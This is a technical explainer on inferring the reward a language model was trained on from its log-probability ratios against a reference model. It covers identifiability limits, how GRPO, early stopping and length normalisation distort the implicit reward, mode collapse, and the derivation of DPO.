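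Even with the right reference and β, the rewards of responses that the reference never produces remain undetermined, because π* gives those responses zero probability whatever their reward. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, so the procedure will return a number for any text. But if the reference gives a response a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, training has almost certainly never sampled or scored it. Its implicit reward then depends on how the network generalises from other responses, and could be far from what the developers' reward function would return.

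### Every policy is optimal for some reward

An earlier section used a log-ratio as a reward to make a chosen distribution optimal. That construction works for any two policies π and π_ref that give every response some probability, and for any positive β. With the reward

r(x,y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

π is the unique optimum, wherever either policy came from.

Exchanging the two models in the running example shows how little this means. Measured against the trained policy at β = 0.5, the reference policy is exactly optimal for a reward of 0.832 for A, −0.168 for B and −1.168 for C. We got these values just by reversing the subtraction, so they are not evidence that the untrained model is pursuing A and avoiding C.

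*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a similar result for training without a penalty: in any environment, any policy is optimal for some reward. In that setting, a policy that gives every action some probability is optimal only if all the actions are equally good, so every other policy is optimal too. The KL penalty makes each policy the only optimum for its own reward, which is a stronger result. But because this holds for every policy, it isn't evidence that any particular model pursues a goal.

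The same caution applies to describing ordinary language-model training as inverse reinforcement learning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that choosing a policy from a set by maximum likelihood on demonstrations is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The candidate rewards are β times the policies' log-probabilities. This result covers next-token prediction, which is maximum likelihood, but it holds whether or not the people who produced the demonstrations were maximising anything.

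Exponential probabilities can also arise without a penalty for deviating from a reference. Economists have long modelled people as choosing the option with the highest value, where each value includes a random shock. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat, 2026) explains that if the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities are a softmax of the values. We therefore can't tell from the probabilities alone whether a policy is penalized for deviating from a reference or always picks the best option under noisy valuations.

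The formula becomes informative when the analyst knows the objective and the reference from another source, such as the developers' training records, because the analyst can then test whether the model's log-ratios reflect its training reward. Suppose the developers used rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C at β = 0.5, but the finished model gives each a probability of one third. Its implicit rewards have gaps of 0.51 and 0.80 instead of 1 each, so the model is not the optimum for that reward.

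Without such records, the analyst can still test a simple hypothesis about the reward. A reward with a free value for every response fits any policy, because it has as many adjustable gaps as the policy has independent probabilities. But suppose A, B and C are 10, 20 and 30 words long, and the hypothesis is that the reward is proportional to length. A reward of 0.1 per word then fits both gaps in π*. No reward per word fits the gaps of 0.51 and 0.80, so the hypothesis could have failed. With thousands of responses and only a few adjustable numbers, a good fit would be strong evidence that the model behaves as though it had that reward.

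A recovered reward can also predict behaviour under new conditions. Suppose the developers train a second model from the same reference with the same reward, but raise β from 0.5 to 1. One analyst has recovered the reward from the first model correctly, and another has dropped the reference and assumed an objective with only an entropy bonus. They make different predictions for the second model:

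| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the reference | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 |
| Without the reference | 0.217 | 0.353 | 0.429 |

Both rewards reproduce the first model perfectly, but only the first analyst correctly predicts the second model, for which C is the least likely response. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the same reason for wanting the actual reward rather than just any reward that fits, and connect it to the Lucas critique in economics. Robert Lucas argued that patterns in people's past decisions may not hold after government policy changes, because people decide differently when their circumstances change.

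### Which token earned the reward

So far, the reward has been one number for each complete response. Assigning it to individual tokens makes the problem harder, although text is unusually convenient for inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that only the reward is unknown, because we already know how each token changes the text.

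The remaining ambiguity is called potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each unfinished text s, with Φ = 0 for finished responses, and change the token rewards to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the text after token a. Over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, and the total changes by −Φ(x), where x is the prompt. This is the same for every response to that prompt, so the optimal policy doesn't change.

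In the earlier tree, a response consists of a or b followed by c or d, and only "ac" has a reward. Three different sets of token rewards all give exactly the same policy at β = 1:

| Token | Original reward | Log-ratio | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, first | 0 | 0.479 | 2 |
| b, first | 0 | −0.954 | 0 |
| c, after a | 2 | 0.566 | 0 |
| d, after a | 0 | −1.434 | −2 |
| c or d, after b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

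The log-ratios come from using the soft value V as Φ. The last column sets Φ to 2 after a and to 0 everywhere else. The original version gives the reward to c, whereas the shifted version gives it to a and takes it away at d. We can't tell from the policy which version is right. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards related by shaping predict the same preferences between complete responses, so collecting more of those preferences wouldn't settle which token deserves the credit either.

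In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number both preserve the optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change can make the resulting policy suboptimal for the original reward. With a KL penalty and a fixed β, however, multiplying the reward changes the policy.

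Cao and colleagues gave a complete description of the rewards that fit a given policy. They worked with an entropy bonus, but replacing the log-probability with the log-ratio extends the result to a KL penalty. For text without discounting, the rewards that make π optimal are

r(s,a) = β log[ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] + V(s) − V(s′)

for any function V that is zero on finished responses. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward, and V is then the soft value for that reward. Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, and no other rewards fit.

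Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The tree has three unfinished texts (the prompt alone, the prompt followed by a, and the prompt followed by b) with two possible next tokens each, so there are six token rewards. The policy supplies one independent probability at each text, which leaves three numbers undetermined. These are the values of V at the three texts, and the value at the prompt is the per-prompt constant from before.

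Treating each token's log-ratio as its own reward amounts to setting the value function V to zero everywhere. Cao and colleagues observe that assuming a constant value function is like assuming a myopic agent, which chooses each action only for its immediate reward. This is a poor assumption for a model trained on a reward given at the end of the response.

Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by fixing some rewards in advance. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) develops the classic identification result of this kind, which Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002. In the tree, fixing the rewards for b and d at zero recovers the original column. Fixing b and c at zero gives 2 for a and −2 for d after a, which is the shifted column. Both columns fit the policy equally well, so the correct one depends on which assumption is true. For language models, the developers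 may know that no reward arrives before the final token. All earlier rewards are then zero, and only the per-prompt constant remains undetermined.

The ambiguity matters only for some uses of the reward. Every version in the table works equally well for training another model on complete responses, even with a different reference or β, because the totals differ only by a constant for each prompt. But if training cuts some responses short, Φ may not be zero at the cut, and the versions can reward different behaviour. They also differ in which steps of an argument they score as good.

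### What a second environment or discount factor adds

A second policy trained on the same reward can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same reward determine it up to a single constant if their environments or discount factors differ in the right way. The discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. RLHF typically uses no discounting, so γ = 1.

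In the tree, with γ = 1, the policy chooses a as its first token with probability 0.807 under both the original and shifted rewards. With γ = 0.5, this probability falls to 0.672 under the original reward, because the reward for c comes one step later and now counts for half as much. Under the shifted reward, it rises to 0.848, because the reward for a is immediate and only the possible loss from d shrinks. Training a second model with γ = 0.5 would therefore show which of the two rewards the developers used.

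For longer responses, two discount factors are not enough. If every response has three tokens, we can add 0.5 to the reward of one possible first token, subtract 1.5 from the reward of every second token that can follow it, and add 1 to the reward of every third token that can follow those. The discounted changes add up to 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0 with γ = 1, and to 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 0 with γ = 0.5. Neither model's behaviour changes, so comparing the models can't reveal the change in reward. Longer responses require more discount factors to rule out changes like this.

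*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement into a test that a program can run on a matrix of the agents' transition probabilities and discount factors. For two agents, the reward is determined up to one constant exactly when the rank of the matrix is one less than twice the number of states. If only the discount factor varies, text fails this test because no token leads back to the prompt. The environment can't vary in plain text either, because the effect of each token is fixed.

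Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough to determine the reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Their examples include weather and stock prices. A prompt is the simplest case, because it stays the same whatever the model writes. We therefore can't recover the per-prompt constant even from many models trained on the same reward. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features makes it easier to identify, as in the example with reward per word, but the result then depends on choosing the right features.

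### How much data the estimate needs

These theorems assume that the analyst knows the policy exactly. An analyst with the weights of both models can compute the probability of any response. But if a company provides only generated text, the analyst has to estimate the policy from samples, and any error in that estimate carries over to the reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied how to recover a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. With n sampled responses, the squared error in the weights and the avoidable part of the KL divergence between the true and estimated policies both fall in proportion to 1/n. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning showed only that the loss falls in proportion to 1/√n. The squared error counts mistakes more heavily when they would change behaviour more. When actions have deterministic effects, as in text, and some choice of weights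 reproduces the policy exactly, this error is about βd/n, and they prove that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

In the example with rewards proportional to length, the only unknown is the reward per ten words, whose true value is 1. If the analyst knows the reference policy and β, the large-sample formula gives a typical error of about 0.07 from 100 responses and 0.007 from 10,000. If the reward also depends on something other than length, more data won't remove the error caused by leaving that out, and the estimate will approach the reward per ten words that best fits the sampled responses. The paper's results are theoretical, and it leaves testing them on practical problems to future work.

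Without known features, estimation can be far slower. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) first estimate the policy and then choose, from all the rewards that fit it, the one with the smallest average square. They describe this as selecting a representative, which may not be the agent's actual reward. The error depends on how smoothly the soft Q-function, the sum of immediate reward and later value, varies with the state. If the state has ten dimensions and the function has bounded slopes, halving the squared error takes about 64 times as much data, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove a matching lower bound that applies even if the analyst knows the shaping function. Their theorems concern a process that runs indefinitely with γ below 1 and whose state gradually stops depending on where it started,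 so the rates don't carry over directly to a model that writes one response and stops.

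## Checking whether a trained model meets the conditions

The rewards recovered so far are correct only if the trained policy is π*. This requires that the developers used the KL-penalised objective, trained until the policy was close to the optimum, and used a network that can represent the optimum. Developers who still have the training reward can test this directly. Outsiders usually have only a training report, so they need to know which details of a run would make the implicit reward wrong, and by how much.

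### A slope test

Because r − β log(π/π_ref) is constant within a prompt at the optimum, as Tang and colleagues proved, a plot of implicit reward against true reward for one prompt should be a line with slope 1. To run the test:

1. Choose prompts whose responses earn different rewards, and sample several responses to each from both the trained model and the reference model.
2. Score them with the full training reward, including any small terms for formatting or length.
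3. Compute the implicit rewards with the β from training, counting any reasoning the model writes as part of the response.
4. Subtract each prompt's average from both numbers, and fit a line to the pooled results.

For π* in the running example, the slope is 1 and there is no scatter.

Sampling from both models matters because a policy that has collapsed onto one answer mostly produces that answer. Its own samples would show almost no scatter, even if its probabilities for the other answers were badly wrong.

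How much scatter is acceptable depends on β. For small departures from the target, KL(π‖π*) is roughly the variance of r − β log(π/π_ref) divided by 2β², where the variance is over responses from the trained policy. A standard deviation of 0.1 therefore means a divergence of about 0.02 at β = 0.5, but about 0.5 at β = 0.1. (Half this variance is the loss that AGRO minimises when it samples from the current policy, so developers who use that method measure the scatter as they train.)

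Pass/fail rewards take only two values, so a straight line always fits the average log-ratio at each value. It is more useful to check whether all passing responses to a prompt have the same log-ratio. Someone with access only to generated text can check this roughly. If the reference model solves a problem by method A twice as often as by method B, the trained model's correct answers should use A twice as often too. The log-odds of passing should also rise by 1/β on every prompt. At β = 0.5, a pass rate of 10% should rise to about 45%, which sampling can confirm. At β = 0.04, the log-odds should rise by 25, which is too much to measure with any realistic number of samples.

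### Runs that stop early or have no penalty

Tan and Hong work out what a policy looks like partway through training, in an idealised case. The policy can take any form, starts at the reference, and follows the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. Their solution implies that after training time t,

β log[ π_t(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = (1 − e^(−βt)) r(x,y) + a constant for the prompt

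If training stops early, the gaps between implicit rewards are all too small by the same factor. Plotted against the gaps in the true reward, they fall on a line with slope below 1, with no scatter. The unfinished policy is also the exact optimum for a larger β, namely β/(1 − e^(−βt)), where t is the training time, so stopping early has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty.

This matters most at small β, because reaching 95% of the full slope takes a time of about 3/β. At t = 10, for example:

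| β | Slope | Log-ratio gap per unit of reward | Gap at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 6.32 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 0.330 | 8.24 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 9.95 | 1,000 |
| 0 | none | 10 | no limit |

For the earlier pair of responses, whose rewards differ by 0.1, π* at β = 0.001 raises the odds of the better response over the other by a factor of more than 10⁴³. After t = 10, the factor is only 2.7. When β is small, the size of the log-ratio depends mainly on how long the developers trained. Multiplying the log-ratio at t = 10 by the published β would give a reward gap of 0.001 instead of 0.1.

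The last row describes a run with no KL penalty. In this idealised case, the log-ratio is t times the reward, plus a constant, so it still ranks responses correctly. But there is no β to multiply it by to recover the reward's scale, and the scale of the log-ratio depends entirely on the amount of training.

Some training runs drop the penalty, especially for reasoning models. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers that argue for dropping it because it is needlessly conservative when models write long chains of reasoning. One of them introduced DAPO, an open-source training system. Other recipes keep the penalty. For instance, *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) penalises divergence from a fixed copy of the starting model. These few examples don't show how common either choice is, so an analyst has to check the particular model.

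Real training also doesn't follow the natural gradient exactly, and without a penalty the difference can be severe. Suppose A and B are correct answers, C is wrong, and the policy has one adjustable score for each. Ordinary gradient ascent on the expected reward changes each score in proportion to that answer's current probability, so A, which starts out more likely, gains faster than B. By the time 99% of answers are correct, the two methods have produced different policies:

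| Answer | Reference | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.925 |
| B, correct | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.065 |
| C, wrong | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Under the ordinary gradient, A's log-ratio is 1.53 and B's is −0.43, although both have a reward of 1. An analyst would conclude that training had discouraged B. With more training, the ratio of A to B grows without limit.

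*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which a KL penalty only counteracts. The example suggests that the algorithm is also partly responsible, because the natural gradient maximises the same objective but keeps A and B at a ratio of two to one.

### The policy that GRPO aims for

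Fan points out that PPO, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and similar algorithms optimise surrogates that approximate the KL-penalised objective. For GRPO, the approximation changes the formula for the final policy. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) worked out which policies this training leaves unchanged.

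They found that the penalty has the right value but the wrong gradient. With u for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), GRPO charges each response β times

1/u + log u − 1

Averaged over responses from the current policy, this equals β KL(π‖π_ref). But the program computes the gradient with the sampled responses held fixed, and the result is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL. (Vojnovic and Yun call it the reverse KL, which is the opposite of the usual convention in RLHF.) For large groups, the final policy then satisfies

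π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = 1 / { 1 − [r(x,y) − m] / (βσ) }

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the final policy. This is the forward-KL ratio from the earlier table of penalties, with βσ in place of β.

The factor σ makes the effective penalty differ from prompt to prompt. Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default β in TRL, a widely used training library. With pass/fail rewards at that value, their formula predicts these results:

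| Reference pass rate | Final pass rate | Reward gap an analyst would recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9996 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.9984 | 0.53 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9984 | 0.81 |

The true reward gap between a pass and a fail is 1 in every row, but an analyst who assumed the ordinary formula would conclude that the developers had rewarded success more on harder problems.

Small groups lose even more information. With two responses per group, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into +1 and −1. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 then train the model exactly as rewards of 0, 1 and 100 would, so nobody could recover the sizes of the gaps from the finished policy.

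Vojnovic and Yun also identify two changes that together restore the exponential form. The first is to weight each penalty term by the ratio of the response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. The second is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The reward then carries a factor of 1 − 1/G for groups of size G, so the slope would be 0.875 with eight responses per prompt. With only the first change, the penalty's effective strength is still βσ, and σ shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. If rewards are pass/fail and β is small, the penalty then doesn't stop the policy from moving all the way to a 100% pass rate.

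*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports runs with a penalty at β = 1, with division by the standard deviation, with both, and with neither. Runs with both needed about as many successful groups of responses as runs with neither, as we would expect if the division weakens the penalty.

The choice of estimator also affects the result. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared two estimates of the KL divergence, GRPO's formula and the plain log-ratio, and they gave different results when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A report that mentions only "a KL penalty" therefore leaves out information an analyst needs.

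Vojnovic and Yun's analysis ignores clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit each update. Once a token's probability has changed by a set factor, often 1.2, further change earns no reward until the program samples new responses. With small steps, this has little effect on the final policy, but it can slow training. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes at least 35 rounds at a factor of 1.2. Clipping is therefore another reason a run may stop short of the optimum, especially for responses that were rare at the start.

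### Tokens, lengths and stages

Many programs apply the KL penalty to one token at a time. If the program also computes each token's gradient with the text so far held fixed, the gradient leaves out an early token's effect on later penalties. In the two-token tree from before, "ac" has a reward of 2, every other sequence has a reward of 0, and β = 1. Training this way still gives c the correct probability of 0.881 after a. But for the first token, the program uses the average reward to come, 0.881 × 2 = 1.762, instead of the soft value of 1.434. The probability of a becomes 0.853 instead of 0.807, and "ad" appears to have a reward 0.33 higher than "bc", although both have a reward of 0.

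Averaging over tokens can also change the effective β. As printed, the objective in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* sums the reward term over a response's tokens but averages the KL penalty over them. For 500-token responses, a published β of 0.04 would then act like a β of 0.00008 on whole responses. If a program divides both terms by the same number, β keeps its usual meaning.

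Dividing each response's update by its own length causes a different error. Suppose a program computes r − m − β log u for each response, where m is the mean reward, and divides it by the number of tokens. Training stops changing the policy when this quotient is the same for every response. The implicit reward, β log u, then equals the true reward plus a constant plus a fixed amount per token. That amount is β times the KL divergence from the reference, divided by the average response length. With β = 0.04, a divergence of 10 and an average of 500 tokens, 500 extra tokens would raise a response's implicit reward by 0.4 even if its true reward were unchanged. In the slope test, response length would explain much of the scatter.

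Some training recipes avoid these problems. *BioAlchemy* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on biology questions, using a token-level loss to stabilise response lengths and removing a normalisation step that biases training according to a question's difficulty. But its reward, which ranges from 0 to 2, also includes small bonuses for formatting and penalties for repeated answers. The model's log-ratio would reflect these terms too, so comparing it with correctness alone would show scatter even at the exact optimum.

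Training in several stages combines different rewards. Suppose the first stage reaches the optimum for r₁ at β₁, and the second uses that policy as its reference and reaches the optimum for r₂ at β₂. Measured from the original reference, the log-ratio is

r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ + a constant for the prompt

Separating the two rewards requires the model from the end of the first stage. If the second stage keeps the original reference instead of switching to that model, r₁ has no effect on the final optimum, but it would still affect the policy if training stopped before reaching that optimum.

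### When the network cannot represent the target

In all the cases so far, the policy could take any form. Dymetman shows what can happen when its form is restricted, using an example small enough to compute exactly. Responses are three tokens long, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A checker gives a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 sequences, and 0 otherwise. The reference model has mildly uneven random probabilities and produces a sequence that earns the reward about 35% of the time.

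The policy in training is a bigram model, which chooses each token by looking only at the one before it. When it picks the last token, it has no access to the first, so it can't represent π*. Dymetman started it at the closest point to the reference that its form allows and ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on the KL-penalised objective, with exact gradients, for a range of values of β. These were the results:

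| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

As β shrinks, the trained policy's share of valid sequences approaches 1, and its entropy falls from about 3.1 to 0.04. π* instead approaches the filtered model (the reference policy restricted to passing responses), whose entropy is about 2.0. Dymetman measured the distance between the trained policy and the filtered model with total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance falls at first, as the policy drops invalid sequences, then rises and settles near 0.67. The closest bigram model that Dymetman could find had a distance of 0.37 from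 the filtered model. Eight random reference models gave the same pattern.

The implicit reward is badly wrong long before the final collapse. All nine valid sequences have a true reward of 1, but at β = 0.2 the implicit reward of the six other than 000, 111 and 222, taken as a group, is about 0.7 lower than that of 000. This error is most of the true reward gap between valid and invalid sequences.

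Dymetman presents the experiment as a case of misspecification, meaning that the set of available policies doesn't contain the target. This explains only part of the collapse. A bigram model that always writes valid sequences must pair each middle token with a single first token and a single last token, so it can cover at most three valid sequences. For example, a policy that wrote only 000, 111 and 222, in the reference model's proportions, would always be valid. From Dymetman's figures, its KL divergence from the reference would be about 1.72, compared with about 2.16 for always writing 000. Its distance from the filtered model would be 0.49. So the policies at the bottom of the table are not the best available bigram models under the objective. The bigram restriction explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but the further fall to one comes from the optimisation.

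The comparison with 0.37 also needs care, because the two bigram models that Dymetman fitted directly to the filtered model are much closer to it than the trained policy is, but produce valid outputs far less often. The one that minimises KL(filtered‖π) produces valid outputs only about 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference, so developers who want correct answers wouldn't choose it. The experiment shows that a small β can remove nearly all the variety in a model's answers, and that a limited model may have to lose some variety to be correct.

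Optimisation alone can cause collapse too. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a policy that could look at both earlier tokens and so could represent the target. At small β it still collapsed, because the large early gains from producing valid sequences pushed it towards a single sequence before the KL penalty had much influence. Training first at a moderate β and then lowering it greatly reduced the problem. Developers can try this without changing the network, but a toy example with 27 sequences doesn't show how well it would work on a language model.

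### Targets that no efficient model can reach

A larger network could easily solve the bigram problem, but Lin and colleagues proved complexity limits that prevent networks of any practical size from matching some targets. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) states such a limit for filtered models. If P ≠ NP, there is an efficient language model and an efficient checker whose filtered model produces a set of responses that no efficient language model can produce exactly.

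Suppose a reference model writes a random logic puzzle followed by a guess at its solution, and a checker passes only correct solutions. Keeping only the outputs that pass gives a filtered model that never begins with an unsolvable puzzle. A language model with the same property would have to determine whether each puzzle had a solution by the time it finished writing the puzzle.

Both results assume that the model can compute its next-token probabilities, and the second concerns only an exact match. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, drop the first assumption and allow a small KL error. They characterise exactly which distributions an efficient program can sample one token at a time when its only memory is the text so far. This limit applies however the model is trained. A random number followed by its prime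 factors is probably not one of these distributions. A program could easily produce the pair by choosing the factors first and multiplying them, but if it has to write the number first, it must then factor it.

These are worst cases, and they don't show that models can't reach ordinary training targets. But Dymetman notes that researchers suspect that even a simple checker, such as one that looks for a particular word, can produce a filtered model that standard networks can't match exactly.

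### Which kinds of collapse the formula predicts

Models trained on pass/fail rewards often become less varied. They get better at solving a problem on the first attempt, but sometimes solve fewer problems than the original model when both get many attempts. Dymetman cites three studies from 2025 and 2026 that found this kind of loss.

A model can have low variety even when training has reached the optimum. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the formula for π* to whole strategies and derives when π* almost always uses the best one. Suppose the reference uses that strategy a tenth of the time. Then π* uses it at least 99% of the time if its reward exceeds every other strategy's by 6.8β, which is only 0.27 at β = 0.04.

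π* keeps responses with equal rewards in the reference model's proportions, so the formula doesn't predict collapse among them. If a checker accepts three ways of solving a problem, and a model that once used all three now uses only one, the model isn't at the optimum for that reward. Lambert gives the usual explanation for this collapse, that minimising a reverse KL divergence only requires a policy to put probability on some high-reward region, so it can leave the others empty with little increase in the divergence.

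*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues instead that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the unique optimum gives every response some probability. This is true of the optimum, but that probability can be 10⁻⁴³, and training may not reach the optimum. Dymetman's bigram model had a KL penalty and gave every sequence a positive probability, but 99.6% of the time it still generated 000.

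Developers can also reduce collapse by changing the divergence. Dymetman reports that Kruszewski and colleagues got more variety by moving from the reverse KL towards the forward KL, and that Li and colleagues improved both single-attempt and many-attempt results with other divergences. These methods make the reward harder to infer from the log-ratio. A model that matched the filtered model exactly would have the same log-ratio for every correct answer to a prompt. That log-ratio would depend only on the reference model's pass rate, not on β or the size of the reward.

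### A checklist

An outsider can check a training report for the items in the first column, and a developer with access to the reward can look for the patterns in the last column.

| Detail of the run | Error in the implicit reward | Pattern in the slope test |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | Scale depends on the amount of training | No β to use, so only the order is testable |
| Training stopped early | All gaps too small | Slope below 1, little scatter |
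| Reference reset during training | Gaps too large when measured from the first reference | Slope of 2 after two full rounds |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Scale differs between prompts | Slope depends on the pass rate |
| GRPO's original penalty | Right order, distorted gaps | A curve, if there are three or more reward levels |
| Updates divided by response length | Long responses score too high | Length explains the scatter |
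| Several stages with different rewards | A mixture of rewards | An earlier reward explains the scatter |
| Collapse onto a few responses | Equal rewards look unequal | Wide scatter at the same reward |

Several of these can occur in one run, and their effects can partly cancel. Early stopping lowers the slope and a reset reference raises it. A slope of 1 is therefore convincing only if the scatter is small and individual prompts have similar slopes.

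### Conclusions that depend on the exact optimum

The same conditions matter to anyone who uses the formula for π* to predict how trained models behave. Tan and Hong use it to study self-correction, in which a model repeatedly revises its own answer. Let T(g|f) be the probability that the model replies with g when its current answer is f. They prove that each answer s has a number V(s) such that

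T(g|f) / T(f|g) = exp[ V(f) − V(g) ]

Physicists call this detailed balance. It means that over many revisions, the model moves from f to g as often as from g to f, and the time it spends on each answer is proportional to exp(−V), where V should be low for good answers.

The proof needs three assumptions. The model must be exactly at the optimum, since the first step substitutes the formula for π*. The reward for a revision must have the form h(g) − h(f), where h measures the quality of an answer. And the pretrained model must be symmetric, in the sense that π_pre(g|f)/π_pre(f|g) equals the ratio of how common g and f are in its training data. Under these assumptions,

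V(s) = −2h(s)/β − log p_data(s) − log Z(s)

(The paper prints −h(s)/β, but reversing a revision changes its reward by twice the difference in h. The slip doesn't affect the proof that V exists.)

Each assumption is doubtful for real models. Any errors in the log-ratio like those in the checklist generally don't cancel between the two directions. Early stopping in Tan and Hong's idealised case is an exception, because it only changes the effective β. The form of the reward implies that the same quality scale applies whatever the current answer is, so it excludes a reward for making the particular change a user asked for. The symmetry assumption is hardest to accept for self-correction, because in ordinary text a correction follows a mistake more often than a mistake follows a correction.

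We can test detailed balance without knowing V. For any three answers, the probability of going from A to B to C and back to A must equal the probability of going around the loop in reverse. If a model revises A to B, B to C and C to A 80% of the time each, and makes each reverse change 10% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.512 and 0.001, so no V exists. Passing the test doesn't confirm the three assumptions, because detailed balance can also arise in other ways.

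Tan and Hong also prove that repeated revision never moves the distribution of answers further from its long-run distribution, as measured by KL divergence. This is true of any process in which the next answer depends only on the current one, and it doesn't mean that the answers improve. Suppose a model corrects a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoils a right one 20% of the time. This process satisfies detailed balance, and in the long run 60% of the answers are right. If 80% are right at the start, the share falls toward 60%, reaching 70% after one revision and 65% after two.

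Another of their theorems puts an upper bound on the average number of revisions a model needs to reach a good answer. It assumes that whenever the current answer isn't good enough, the next revision lowers V by at least some fixed amount on average. This is close to assuming that self-correction works, and someone would have to measure whether it holds for a particular model.

For reasoning models trained with pass/fail rewards, Tan and Hong derive a formula for the distance to the target, KL(π*‖π), that uses only the current and target pass rates. The formula depends on the policy having followed the idealised path from the reference to π*. Dymetman's bigram models didn't follow that path. At β = 0.02, their average pass rate was 0.996 and the target's was practically 1, so the formula gives a distance of about 0.004. The actual distance averaged 5.86.

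## Training the log-ratio directly on preferences

The checks in the previous section apply to policies trained on an explicit reward. When that reward would only be an estimate from human comparisons, developers can skip it and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, does this by substituting the inverted formula for π* into the Bradley–Terry model.

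### Deriving the loss

Call the response a rater picked y_w and the one the rater rejected y_l. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that choice is σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). Each reward is the implicit reward of π* plus β log Z(x), which cancels from the difference just as it did when the rewards were known:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

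DPO replaces π* with the policy in training, π, and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Computing the loss for a pair of responses takes four numbers, the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model, and requires no text generation during training. Z(x) also cancels from the corresponding ranking model when raters rank several responses instead of picking between two.

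*Direct Preference Optimization* also gives the gradient. With r̂ for the implicit reward, each update moves the parameters in the direction

β σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) × [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

The term in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(…) is ½ at the start of training, then approaches 1 for pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly and 0 for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. In the paper's experiments, removing this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

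Ideally, the reference model generates the responses that raters compare. For public datasets whose responses came from another model, the paper recommends first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference.

### A reward model by construction

In a model trained by reinforcement learning, the log-ratio matches the reward only if training got close to the optimum. DPO fits the log-ratio directly to the raters' choices, with the same loss that developers use for an explicit reward model. If developers stop DPO early, the reward model is poorly fitted, but the log-ratio still gives its prediction of what raters prefer. The Bradley–Terry model also fixes the unit of reward, since a reward gap of 1 between two responses always means a predicted 73% preference for the higher-reward one.

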